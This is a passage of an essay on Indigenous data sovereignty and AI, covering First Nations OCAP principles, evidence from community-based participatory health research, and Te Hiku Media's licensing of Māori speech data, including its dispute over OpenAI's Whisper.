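Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a resolution that the chiefs adopted by consensus on 3 December 2025, is the fullest recent application of OCAP to AI. It calls for strict regulations, in line with OCAP, that would make AI systems transparent, compensate First Nations for the use of their data and knowledge, and secure their sovereignty over data. Under the resolution, the federal government should obtain First Nations' free, prior and informed consent before using AI in services that affect them. The chiefs also asked for a national strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026. Their complaints, familiar from older research, are that outsiders have used First Nations data for profit and given little back, and that some have built products that misrepresent First Nations languages.

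First Nations in Quebec and Labrador had already adopted their own position, which their health and social services commission (CSSSPNQL) publishes. The guidelines in CSSSPNQL's *The Digital Territory of First Nations Quebec-Labrador* draw on the region's experience with research ethics. The working group offers them to AI developers and others as voluntary tools to use or adapt. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, from July 2026, reports a more concrete proposal by Krystal Tsosie, who wants communities to set the research questions and house health data and samples on ancestral land.

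Keeping possession of data requires more equipment for AI than it did for surveys. A community can store a database on a modest server, but training or running a large model on the data may require sending it to someone else's computers. In November 2026, Jonathan Dewar, head of the First Nations Information Governance Centre, discussed this problem in PolCommTech's *Indigenous Governance, Digital Sovereignty and AI Policy* (2026), including gaps in a federal programme for computing infrastructure.

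A more basic problem is that AI developers often take material without asking anyone. In CPAC's *IA et désinformation* (2026), Carmen Jones, director of research and data management at Chiefs of Ontario, an organisation of First Nations leaders, says she worries that people take ceremonies posted online and have AI analyse them, possibly wrongly. The federal ethics policy would not stop a researcher from doing the same, because it requires no ethics review or community engagement for research on publicly available information, although it encourages researchers to seek culturally informed advice. Many benchmarks consist of text already online, so a university team in Canada could build one about First Nations without asking any of them.

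*AI Reflections* (2025), guidance from UBC Indigenous Initiatives, defines Indigenous data very broadly, as all data about Indigenous peoples, from them, or collected from their territories. This includes newspaper articles, satellite images and many holiday photographs. The definition makes sense for identifying who has an interest in the data, but a rule about permission would also need a way to rank claims. For example, it would be unreasonable to require a council's approval for a reporter's article about its meeting.

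### Could a community bury a finding?

If a study finds that violence against women is common in a community and that its leaders have done little about it, leaders who can block publication could protect themselves at the women's expense. This worry deserves more weight than complaints about academic freedom, because the people who lose are members of the community that the rules exist to protect. Schnarch himself expected that some research would "be held hostage" until the two sides found better ways of working together.

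In *The essential conditions needed to implement the Indigenous Youth Mentorship Program*, a study conducted under OCAP, an advisory circle of Elders, community leads and researchers approved all the findings before publication. Schnarch compares such review to the peer review that academics readily accept, and to Statistics Canada's practice of reviewing its own analyses before release. Neither comparison is quite right, because an author rejected by one journal can try another, while a researcher refused by a community has no second community to ask, and Statistics Canada would cause a scandal if it withheld an unemployment figure to avoid embarrassment. The comparisons support checking a paper for mistakes, but not vetoing a paper that has none.

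Kahnawake gave up the veto and chose to publish disagreements instead. Schnarch calls this right to dissent an elegant solution, and says that partners very rarely have to use it because they are motivated to settle their differences. He may be right, though dissent could also be rare because authors tone down their papers to avoid it. Still, the project has published disappointing results, reporting in 2005 that measures of body fat among Kahnawake's schoolchildren had risen over eight years despite the programme.

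Federal policy is nearly the same. Researchers should let the community help interpret the data and review the findings. If a disagreement persists, researchers must either let the community make its views known or report the disagreement accurately. The policy states that this does not give the community a right to block publication. It also allows research critical of Indigenous governments to go ahead without the usual engagement of their leaders. Its example is Sisters in Spirit, a project the Native Women's Association of Canada launched in 2005. The association interviewed the families of missing and murdered women and asked whether public institutions, including Indigenous ones, had protected the women.

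Publishing both views works for disputes about meaning, but it does little when publication itself causes the harm. In Barrow, the newspapers would have printed the headline about alcoholics and left out the town's objection. A dissenting note also cannot make a sacred story secret again. For restricted knowledge, the federal policy relies on an agreement reached before the research starts. This seems right, because researchers can decline the work if they don't accept what the community wants kept private, while a community that objects only after seeing the results may simply dislike them.

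Possession complicates this division because a rule against vetoes helps only researchers who already have the data, and a community that holds its own records can refuse to hand them over. Under the health survey's protocol, for instance, local authorities could withhold their community's statistics. It is hard to know how often such refusals keep members from learning something they needed to know, because studies that never began have no findings to examine. As First Nations gain possession of more of their data, the federal policy's guarantee of publication will matter less.

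Control by a community can also threaten its members' privacy. Schnarch describes a community of about a thousand people that wanted to know which children were sniffing solvents. An outside researcher proposed confidential interviews, which would produce results in about two years without naming the children. Instead, a few respected adults went from classroom to classroom and asked "Who sniffs?", and the other children pointed. It took an afternoon, and the families were offered counselling and treatment. Schnarch tells the story partly to praise quick, useful local research, but concedes that an ethics board would probably have called it unethical. The children who were identified had no chance to refuse. Under federal policy, researchers may not pass personal information to community partners without the participant's consent, and that protection should still apply after any transfer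 of ownership to the community.

The Kahnawake clause would suit AI tests fairly well. If a developer and a community disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is respectful or safe, the developer could score the model against both sets of judgements and publish both results. Rankings of AI systems usually list one score per system, so the score based on the community's judgements would have to appear in the same table to have any effect.

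### Communities with no council

First Nations can insist on these rules because they have governments, but who speaks for a First Nation may be disputed. Kahnawake has both an elected band council and a traditional government. The website Mohawk Nation News, which is partisan on the question, argues that Canada unconstitutionally imposed band councils on the Mohawks. It reported that a group of Mohawk women in a legal dispute had refused to appoint a spokesperson because, they said, their law requires each of them to speak for herself. On that view, nobody could sign an agreement that binds the whole community. The diabetes project worked through an advisory board created for the purpose, so the researchers at least did not have to decide which government was legitimate.

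Federal policy advises researchers to get approval from both elected leaders and customary authorities, and to inform their university's ethics board if the two disagree. This is sensible, but it leaves an outside institution to decide how to handle a dispute over who governs. The policy also notes that most people who identify as Indigenous live outside separate Indigenous communities, many of them in cities. It therefore allows organisations such as friendship centres, which serve Indigenous people in towns, to be treated as communities, but warns that participants may not accept them as representatives.

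Most of the groups that AI tests describe would find it harder than First Nations do to control research about themselves. Schnarch observes that many principles of group ethics could also apply to Montrealers of Haitian origin or men with prostate cancer. But Aboriginal peoples have constitutional rights and a distinct legal status in Canada that these groups lack. An association of prostate cancer patients, for example, cannot forbid research on the disease or ban a university from conducting it.

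Speakers of a regional dialect, members of a religious minority and pregnant women who ask a chatbot for advice have no council and no list of who belongs. A developer can invite a charity or a religious leader to speak for them, but people who disagree with that choice cannot vote the speaker out. A developer that appoints an advisory board instead decides which opinions count as the community's, and can replace board members who cause trouble. Arnstein would have called that placation. Organisations with real memberships, such as some run by disabled people, are more credible representatives, though only of those who joined.

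The federal policy describes a community as a group with a shared identity or interest that can act or express itself collectively. Many groups that AI systems affect can't do so. The policy warns that the least organised communities are the most vulnerable to exploitation, so rules that depend on a governing body give the least protection to the communities that most need it. The policy encourages researchers to build local capacity, and developers could likewise help to pay for organising, but that takes years, and a new AI model may be out within months.

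OCAP also works best when a single steward holds the data. The health survey comes close, because First Nations organisations collect the answers and keep the files. A developer who builds a safety test from insults posted on public websites starts with material that thousands of people have already copied, so the targets of those insults cannot take possession of it. They could hold new test items that they wrote themselves and had not yet shown to a developer, although running a test without revealing its questions raises technical problems.

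## Whether shared control changed results in American health research

The First Nations rules rest on a claim of right, so their defenders could still support them even if the rules made no difference to the research. Predictions 4 and 5 are about consequences, namely that communities that share ownership will get more use from the results, and that people who see no return will refuse to take part or withdraw. Much of the evidence on such questions comes from US health research, where participatory action research is usually called community-based participatory research (CBPR).

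In community-based participatory research (CBPR), a university and one or more community organisations share the leadership and resources of a study on a health problem that matters to the community. The ideal is an equal partnership, whereas Fals Borda and Tandon wanted the people studied to control the research. The US government has funded hundreds of CBPR projects, so researchers can compare them.

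### The survey of 200 partnerships

The biggest comparison is the Research for Improved Health study, described in *Impact of Participatory Health Research* (Oetzel, Wallerstein and colleagues, 2018). The study team identified 294 projects that had federal funding in 2009. In 2011 the team sent a questionnaire to the head of each project, and 200 replied. Each project head could name up to four partners, three from the community and one academic. In 2012 the team sent a second questionnaire to the 404 people named and the 200 heads, and 450 answered. Only 194 of the 450 were community partners, so most of those judging the partnerships were academics or project heads.

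The first questionnaire collected mainly facts, such as who had approved the project on the community's behalf, what share of the budget went to community partners, and who decided on hiring and money. The second collected opinions. Respondents rated the trust and leadership in their partnership, how well it worked as a team (called "synergy" in the study), and how far community members had taken part in tasks such as choosing methods and interpreting findings. They also rated the project's results, including long-range outcomes such as policy changes, better health and additional funding. One question was how much the project "did or will" improve the community's health, so respondents could count improvements they only expected.

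The average project gave 36 per cent of its money to community partners, but the share varied widely. A tribal government or health board had approved about a quarter of the projects.

The team then averaged the answers within each project and fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions used to check whether data are compatible with a proposed chain of influences. Across the 161 projects analysed, those with good relationships tended to have more synergy. Shared control of resources and a larger budget share for the community were associated with more community involvement in the research. Synergy and involvement were both associated with intermediate gains, such as a stronger reputation for the partner organisations, and these gains were associated with long-term outcomes. The model fitted the data reasonably well, but a different chain might have fitted too.

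The simple correlations are more useful than the model for the question of ownership. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Feature of the partnership | Correlation with intermediate outcomes | Correlation with long-range outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a tribal government or health board | −.05 | .01 |
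| Share of budget going to the community | .05 | .09 |
| Shared control of resources | .24 | .24 |
| Community involvement in the research | .34 | .20 |
| Quality of relationships | .56 | .38 |
| Synergy | .59 | .43 |

Formal approval was essentially uncorrelated with the reported results, and the community's share of the money was only very weakly correlated with them. Shared control of resources had a modest correlation, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Relationships between colleagues look far more important, but part of that difference probably comes from the method. The same people rated the relationships and the outcomes on the same questionnaire, and someone who likes their colleagues will tend to rate both highly. The facts about approval and budgets came from a separate questionnaire, so this tendency didn't inflate their correlations with the outcomes.

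### Approval, agreements and money

An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Enhancing stewardship of community-engaged research through governance* (Oetzel, Villegas and colleagues, 2015), looked more closely at approval. It compared projects approved by a tribal government, health board or public health office with two other groups: those approved by agency staff or an advisory board, and those approved by individuals or with no community approval.

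Projects with governmental approval had at least 4.8 times the odds of community control over resources compared with other projects. They also had at least about six times the odds of having a written agreement, at least about six times the odds of having an agreement about data use, and at least about seven times the odds of having an agreement about who approves publications.

These agreements are the closest thing in the study to OCAP or the Kahnawake code. The differences are large but unsurprising, because governments are used to making contracts and can often keep researchers out, while an advisory board set up by a project can seldom do either. The number of agreements also doesn't show whether anyone ever had to enforce one.

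Governmental approval was associated with community control of resources in the 2015 analysis, but in the 2018 paper it had a slightly negative correlation (−.12, not statistically significant) with shared control. The scoring may explain this difference. For questions such as who hires staff, the 2018 paper lists the answers as 1 for the community, 2 for the academics and 3 for both. A high score therefore seems to mean that the partners decided jointly, and a tribe that ran the budget alone may have scored low. If so, the correlation of .24 is evidence for sharing control with a university, but doesn't show whether a community does better still with sole control, which is closer to what OCAP requires.

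Later work combined several of these features into one measure of "structural governance". Sanchez-Youngman, Boursaw and colleagues (2021) developed the measure in *Structural Community Governance* using data from 179 projects, and found that projects that scored higher reported more community involvement. Oetzel, Boursaw and colleagues (2022) traced the steps linking governance to results in *Exploring theoretical mechanisms of community-engaged research*, using answers from 453 people in 165 projects between 2016 and 2018. Their measure covered who approved the project, whether the partners made joint decisions about resources and how they shared the budget.

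In the model, a project one standard deviation higher on governance scored .19 of a standard deviation higher on community involvement. The next two links, from involvement to benefits for the partners and from those benefits to projected outcomes, had coefficients of .40 and .88. Multiplying the three gives about .07, a very small effect of governance on projected outcomes. The same calculation gives about .63 for "collective empowerment", which covers whether partners think the project follows participatory principles, suits the community and gives them influence. But here too, both the predictor and the outcome are opinions.

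A further analysis in the 2022 paper tested which combinations of features reliably accompanied high community involvement in the research. Its results are more favourable to formal governance. Of the 165 projects, 81 had capable partners, good relationships and a strong sense of empowerment, but weak governance. This was the only combination that fell significantly short of the study's threshold for reliability. So people can get on well and feel influential in a project where community members do little of the research. Formal governance seems to have a clearer effect on who takes part in the work than on how people rate the results.

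### How trust builds from one project to the next

In *Uncovering the Benefits of Participatory Research*, Jagosh, Macaulay and colleagues (2012) tried to follow partnerships as they developed, which surveys taken at one moment cannot do. They used a realist review, which looks for what works, for whom and in what circumstances instead of calculating an average effect. From 7,167 abstracts they identified 23 partnerships, described in 276 publications. Ann Macaulay had helped to run the diabetes project at Kahnawake, so the review is partly an assessment of participatory research by people who practise it.

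The review found that partnerships could make research fit local culture, help with recruitment and keep work going through gaps in funding. Disagreements sometimes helped, when they led to useful negotiation. The review also included cases where these benefits did not appear. The reviewers think the successes build on each other, because partners who have achieved something together find the next project easier and their work improves.

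Jagosh, Bush and colleagues (2015), in *A realist evaluation of community-based participatory research*, interviewed 24 people from 11 of these partnerships to find out how this happens. One doctor had gone to a community group's meetings for three years during her training, saying each time that she had nothing to offer. When she could finally start a project, the group's director phoned a sister agency working on asthma and vouched for her, and the agency welcomed her at once. Trust can pass from one organisation to another in this way, so the second doesn't need to spend years testing the researcher.

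Partners can also lose trust. An academic in another partnership said the question of trust came up every time they made a decision about resources. This suggests that the survey's separate measures of relationships and control over money may overlap. A university that keeps the whole budget may struggle to maintain good relationships, in which case the statistical model's estimate for relationships would include part of the effect of control over money.

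Some communities used what they had learned. In one, where people had avoided even saying the word "cancer", women began approaching project members in public to ask for screening appointments. When men wanted help too, the partnership became a non-profit organisation. Another partnership persuaded a state health department to change how it paid for cancer screening, and the new policy applied statewide. The people interviewed in these accounts credit trust, experience and shared decisions, but do not mention ownership of the data.

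### Programmes with and without community engagement

Controlled trials can measure success without relying on partners' opinions of it. *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups* (O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) combined 131 studies, 86 per cent of them American, that compared programmes involving community members with groups that had little or no such involvement.

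They measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 would mean that the average person in the programme scored one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group. For health behaviours, such as diet or smoking, the average effect was .33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .26 to .40. For health outcomes, such as weight and blood pressure, it was .16 (.06 to .27). These are respectable results for public health programmes, but they may not last. In the 20 studies that measured behaviour again later, the average effect was .09 (−.23 to .34).

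Programmes that gave communities more power did not consistently have larger effects. The average effect on behaviour was .31 when the community itself had identified the health need, .32 when professionals designed the programme in collaboration with the community, and .25 when they only consulted it. The largest effect, .47, came from programmes that community members delivered, often without having had any part in the design, a role that carries very little power on Arnstein's ladder.

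The differences could be due to chance (p = .10). Trials of programmes delivered by community members were also smaller, averaging about 310 participants, compared with more than 1,000 where the community had identified the need. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues suspect that the smaller programmes were more intensive, with more one-to-one teaching. The trials therefore do not show whether health improves more when communities control the planning or when they leave it to professionals.

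Most of the trials could not isolate the effect of engagement, because in 118 of the 131 the programme also differed from the comparison in other ways. Participants might have benefited from the extra advice or attention regardless of who planned it. The other 13 trials changed only the involvement of community members, for example by having either a peer or a health professional teach the same material. Their average effect was .34, almost the same as in the other studies. Thirteen varied studies are probably too few to give a precise answer. Taken literally, their result would mean that engagement produced the whole effect and the content of the programmes contributed nothing, which is hard to believe.

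### Missing failures and unequal starting points

A partnership that collapsed in its first year probably could not have answered a questionnaire in 2011. The 2022 study chose most of its projects from those with at least two years of funding left, and asked their leaders to nominate the other respondents. Of the 23 partnerships in the Jagosh review, three had ended by the time of the follow-up, and nine more declined or did not reply. Jagosh and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about partnerships that broke up.

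These gaps make CBPR look more successful than it is on average. Their effect on the link between control and results is less obvious. Including the missing partnerships would strengthen the link if most of them failed because a university kept all the power, but weaken it if most failed because a council and a university spent two years arguing over a data agreement.

Communities in the Research for Improved Health surveys were not randomly assigned to have control or not. A community organisation trusted with a large budget probably already has an accountant, experienced staff and political connections, and might have done well under any arrangement. Good results could also lead to shared control, since a university may share more money once a project has gone well. A much better test than another survey, however large, would be for a funder to take partnerships willing to accept either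 arrangement and choose at random which ones would have the community organisation hold the grant.

### Who speaks, and who pays for the time

All this research treats the views of a few community partners as a guide to how the community has fared. Critics of overseas aid had attacked the same assumption years earlier. Participatory development arose in the 1980s as an alternative to planning by outside experts, influenced by the British development scholar Robert Chambers, according to Alliance magazine's *Participation*. By 2001 it was an orthodoxy. In the essay collection *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, Cooke and Kothari (2001) argued that it could itself lead to the unjust exercise of power.

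One of their worries was that participation strengthens people who are already powerful. Landowners, officials and educated men tend to speak most at a village meeting, and poorer people may not dare to contradict them. Once the meeting has agreed on a plan, the plan becomes "what the village wants" and is harder to oppose than an order from a distant ministry. Even villagers who speak freely may adapt to the outsiders. In a chapter on a farming project in western India, the anthropologist David Mosse described how people learned to ask for what the project could supply.

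Participation also takes time, which poor people can seldom spare. Outside experts earn a salary for attending a meeting, while a farmer loses a morning's work and a mother has to find childcare. Civil-society groups that help test AI systems without pay, as in the Indian health project Samiksha, face a similar burden.

The worry about elites applies to the American surveys. At most three or four community members represented each project, and its leader had chosen them. The 2018 study also included personal capacity as an intermediate outcome, which respondents rated using statements such as "Enhanced my own reputation". A project could score well on this outcome by advancing the careers of its community representatives, even if it did nothing for their neighbours.

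Practitioners have generally accepted that these problems occur, but they deny that participation causes them. Local elites also influence planning done without participation, since a ministry official will often consult the same landowner in private. Facilitators can hold separate meetings for women or tenants and pay people for their time. Hickey and Mohan's 2004 collection, *Participation, from tyranny to transformation?*, offers a more ambitious reply, treating participation as part of wider politics rather than as a technique for running meetings. Fals Borda had something similar in mind when he attached his research to a peasant movement. This is a good answer to the charge that participation ignores power, but political organising takes up even more of people's time.

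Health researchers can at least budget for the time, but funding does not remove the delay caused by formal community review. *Community Protections in American Indian and Alaska Native Participatory Research*, a review of published studies, notes that researchers sometimes describe community review as a barrier for this reason. It also argues that the delay is worth accepting because outside investigators may misjudge the risks and benefits to the community. Investigators badly misjudged them in the Havasupai research.

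### Use of the results, and willingness to take part

Prediction 4, on use of the results, has weak support here. Partnerships that shared control of resources reported somewhat better outcomes, but those with formal community approval did not. The surveys measured general benefits, not whether anyone used the findings. None of these studies compared communities that own their data with equally well-organised ones that only receive the results.

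A case study in the 2018 paper illustrates why organisation matters so much. The NICOS Chinese Health Coalition, a community organisation in San Francisco, worked with two universities on a trial in which lay health workers encouraged Chinese immigrants to get screened for bowel cancer. NICOS had a subcontract from the University of California and hired the health workers itself. The trial increased screening, and NICOS saw a chance to promote training and jobs for such workers more widely. But NICOS was already highly regarded before the research began, and the city had just gained a Chinese American mayor. As with the Colombian movement that took back the seminary's land, the community's political strength may explain more of the outcome than its rights over the research do.

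The evidence for prediction 5, on refusal and withdrawal, is suggestive but indirect. The interviews show that people who trust a partnership and value its aims keep working in it, even with less money. They provide little evidence about refusal because they included no one who had refused or left.

One interview also suggests a limit to the prediction. An academic who worked with two neighbourhoods said that people in the first arrived with "an earned scepticism" and bargained hard, which made the partnership strong. The second neighbourhood had no bad experience of research and welcomed the academics so warmly that the interviewee thought less scrupulous people could easily have exploited it. If that is typical, communities refuse after they have been let down, and outsiders who offer nothing in return may well get what they want the first time they ask.

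## Māori speech data and the licence that guards it

Every partnership in those American surveys included academic researchers. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, ran its own project and brought in technical help when needed. Five tribes collectively own the station, which has broadcast and recorded in te reo Māori, the Māori language, since 1990, after a long decline in its use. According to Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the proportion of Māori who spoke the language had fallen from 90 per cent to 12 within a generation.

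In 2016 the station's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, set out to interview native speakers in their nineties. He wanted a transcript beside each interview so that learners could look up what they heard, but few people knew the language well enough to write one. Software could transcribe the interviews only after training on speech that somebody had already transcribed. Te Hiku therefore prepared sentences covering the full range of sounds in the language and asked people to read them aloud. Even a learner could do this, and each recording already had a transcript because the speaker was reading from it.

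Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, told the Northern Advocate that about 200 hours of speech would be enough to build a speech recogniser. An appeal on Facebook brought in one hour in its first few days. Te Hiku also contacted every Māori group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to whichever sent in the most recordings. Within ten days in 2018, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. With these and an open-source model from Mozilla, Te Hiku built a recogniser that was 86 per cent accurate.

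A year earlier, Google, Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission had run an appeal that collected more than 67,000 place names for an app to teach their pronunciation. Waatea News (2022) reported that Google then told its partners its voice platform could not recognise Māori. Te Hiku evidently didn't struggle to collect recordings after this, although the fifth prediction is that people who see no return will refuse the next request. Perhaps this was because people knew the station. One contributor, Te Mihinga Komene, who recorded 4,000 phrases, remembered the promise that "you still own your audio". But the prize and the rivalry between groups must account for some of the 310 hours, and nobody ran the same competition under an ordinary release form for comparison.

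### A better score and a worse model

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), who work at Te Hiku, report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training data later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The word error rate, roughly the share of words the software gets wrong, fell from 27 to 10 per cent on a benchmark that Te Hiku built itself. The team had also switched to a newer type of model, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the extra data alone.

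Te Hiku considered more than the error rate when deciding what to release. One update lowered the error rate, but the language specialists who read the transcripts found that it no longer handled the local accent. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for the word spelled "whakarongo" (to listen). Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one transcribed "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which is gibberish.

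The same update confused two common tense markers. The specialists were willing to release it with that fault, because either word made a grammatical sentence, but not with the accent fault, which misrepresented the speech of the tribes the station answers to. The engineers suspected that the accent fault came from 930 hours of English they had added, in which an "h" sound is usually spelled with a plain h. They corrected it with about 90 hours of the volunteers' recordings, which contain many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages.

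An outside developer who looked only at the error rate would have released the faulty version. This supports the first prediction, about tests that a community sets itself, but only partly, because the specialists were judging their employer's model by their own standard.

### What the licence allows

Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. In the Pulitzer Center report, Jones objects that the people who once beat the language out of Māori would be selling it back to them. Te Hiku also has a reason not to give the recordings away, which is that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology. Its 2022 article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* quotes this reason from the station's licence. Companies with engineers and computers can do far more with a public dataset than a village school can.

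The Kaitiakitanga licence is named after the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku has written several versions, including one for each of its main tools, and they share most of their terms.

Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the data, not the owner. Unlike an owner, who may normally sell, a guardian has duties to the people the data came from, including the dead and their descendants. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who process their own recordings with Te Hiku's software remain the guardians of those recordings. Under the version for Rongo, a pronunciation app, recordings stay on the learner's phone unless the learner chooses to share them. Sharing makes Te Hiku Media the guardian of both the recording and the app's scores for it, and Te Hiku may then use them to improve its models. The Rongo licence contains no procedure for taking a recording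 back, which seems hard to reconcile with what Komene remembered.

Anyone else who wants the data or the tools has to ask Te Hiku, which decides each request according to tikanga (Māori custom). This applies inside the organisation too, and Jones says Te Hiku has parted with data scientists who "just want access to our data".

Any benefit from the data must return to its source, and the licence requires reinvestment in Te Hiku's mission of passing on the language, so money would probably go to Te Hiku's own programmes. That is reasonable for a charity that five tribes own, but a contributor from the far south would have to trust that the benefit was shared.

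*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the uses barred to anyone who connects software to Te Hiku's models: surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori language, and anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. The last of these leaves Te Hiku a great deal to interpret. Without the ban on building collections, a company that never used the original recordings could still run its own audio through Te Hiku's recogniser and train a competitor on the transcripts. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription service, calls this a direct violation.

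Users of the models must sign a legally binding agreement, so Te Hiku could sue a user who broke it. The CARE principles for Indigenous data offer no such remedy. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains that a New Zealand government lab, with Te Hiku's permission, made the licence its default for cultural content. Mozilla has explored something similar for its public collection of donated voices.

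### Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech in dozens of languages. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English. They used software to discard transcripts that seemed machine-generated and to check that the speech and text were in the same language.

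OpenAI's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. That is more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Software had identified the languages, so some of the audio may not have been Māori. OpenAI let anyone download the models but kept the audio private.

Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) at Te Hiku responded with the post *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. Its central questions, which Willison (2023) quotes, are where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make a derived work and release it publicly. Better transcription would not answer any of them. Jones told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that AI could certainly help revive languages, but "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri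 should speak Māori".

OpenAI did not respond to the Foundation's request for comment. The closest thing to a reply came from outside the company, in *Māori language governance & removal*, a public discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. There, mmitchell proposed that the developers work with Māori on how their data may be used and retrain Whisper without the language. Sanchit Gandhi, who answered questions about the models in the discussion, pointed out that only OpenAI could retrain them because no one else had the training data. He suggested that users instead set the probability of Māori to zero in Whisper's first step, which predicts the language being spoken.

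That would stop Whisper from labelling speech as Māori, but the model would keep everything it had learned, and anyone with a copy of the model could undo the change. It would also take the tool away from Māori speakers who found it useful. Mahelona replied that Te Hiku wanted to know what the data were, where they came from and how OpenAI had obtained them, but was not asking for the data themselves.

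The licence could not help because it binds only people who need the permission it grants, and there is no sign that OpenAI used anything from Te Hiku's collection. Te Hiku had a moral claim as well as the possession that OCAP requires, and it kept control of its recordings. But possession protected only the copies it held, so Te Hiku could not control who built models of the language.

Even a developer who needed the licensed copy might never see the licence. Noh (2026), in *The Data We Don't See*, describes an audit of more than 1,800 datasets used to train AI. Over half of the licences were in the wrong category, and more than 70 per cent of the datasets lacked critical attribution information. Te Hiku deals with each applicant directly, which is slow but avoids this problem as long as applicants keep to the agreement.

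### Why the law does not fill the gap

A Māori speaker who found their own voice in Whisper's training data might have a claim. In many countries a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and that person can ask to see it or have it deleted. But this right belongs only to the person recorded, not to someone whose grandmother appears in a recording or whose dialect a model transcribes badly. Kukutai notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy and that the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty.

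Copyright belongs to whoever made a recording or wrote a text, often a broadcaster or publisher. That owner might be able to sue over unauthorised copying, although countries differ on whether AI training falls under an exception. Copyright does not cover a language's words, grammar or accent, so a developer can learn them from any recording it may lawfully use. Copyright also expires, whereas Māori guardianship is a duty to later generations.

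Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples comes closest to Te Hiku's claim. It gives Indigenous peoples a collective right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property in it. But the Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, and its demands are addressed to states. According to guidelines from the University of Waikato (2024), it supports Indigenous rights but creates no direct way to enforce them. The guidelines call for changes to New Zealand's intellectual property law to carry out recommendations by the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown.

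Māori have more support in domestic law than most peoples. Under the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, they keep authority over their taonga, or treasures, and New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as one. But the Treaty is an agreement with the Crown, and OpenAI is not a party to it. Kukutai concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse.

### Two African licences

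Two licences for African language data let outsiders use the data but are designed to make them contribute. Legal researchers at the University of Pretoria led the work on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, named after an Igbo phrase for building up a community. Under this licence, people in Africa and other developing countries may use a dataset for free if they credit it, while users in rich countries must give something back, in money or another form. Researchers in South Africa drew up the Esethu framework alongside a collection of isiXhosa speech. It lets Africans use the data for free and charges companies from elsewhere a licence fee, which goes towards collecting more data.

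Both licences are more open than Te Hiku's, at least to Africans. A start-up in Nairobi does not have to persuade a guardian that its purpose is good. But speakers who dislike a product cannot stop it if its maker is African or has paid. Because the terms depend on where users are based, a foreign company could also evade them by setting up a local subsidiary or paying a local partner to do the training.

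Whoever issues the dataset has to notice breaches of the terms and perhaps sue in another country, which a university or small company can seldom afford. These licences are no better than Te Hiku's at stopping scraping, and a dataset that thousands of people may download free is much easier to copy unnoticed than one that never leaves Kaitaia. The African approach still seems more promising for communities that mainly want investment, since large companies with legal departments often prefer to pay, but it offers much less to communities that want to be able to refuse.

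### The case for open data

Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser on Mozilla's open-source software and later ones with an open-source toolkit from Nvidia. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, advised other communities to adopt open software but keep their data off free platforms such as YouTube. A critic could fairly say that this approach uses shared resources without contributing much in return. Te Hiku can answer that a recording of an elder, unlike a programmer's own code, also belongs to people other than the person who publishes it.

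The harm to smaller languages is a more serious objection. Te Hiku had a large population to draw on, an archive, and $15 million in funding by the time of Mahelona's talk. Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest coast, has around a dozen speakers left. If people must apply to use its recordings, the one student willing to build something with them may give up. Guardians also have limited time. Te Hiku Media warns in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that it cannot respond to every request and puts Indigenous communities first. That is a sensible priority, but other applicants who get no reply still cannot use the data.

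*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges that fear of exploitation sometimes leads people to withhold knowledge even from their own community, which stops it from being passed on. Sharing data by permission can still work, as when a Cook Islands researcher used the Māori data as a base and reached roughly 70 per cent accuracy with only tens of hours of Cook Islands speech.

Some Māori have also objected to closure. Karaitiana Taiuru, an ethicist who compares data to land and supports Indigenous control of it, argued on a personal blog that Māori are perhaps the biggest culprits in commercialising the language. Taiuru's examples include dictionaries that people must buy and new technical terms that their inventors don't share. Taiuru also complains that nobody speaks out until a Māori-owned business is threatened. Whoever controls the best recordings of a language has an advantage over competitors,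 whatever their motives. The five tribes in the far north also do not represent all Māori.

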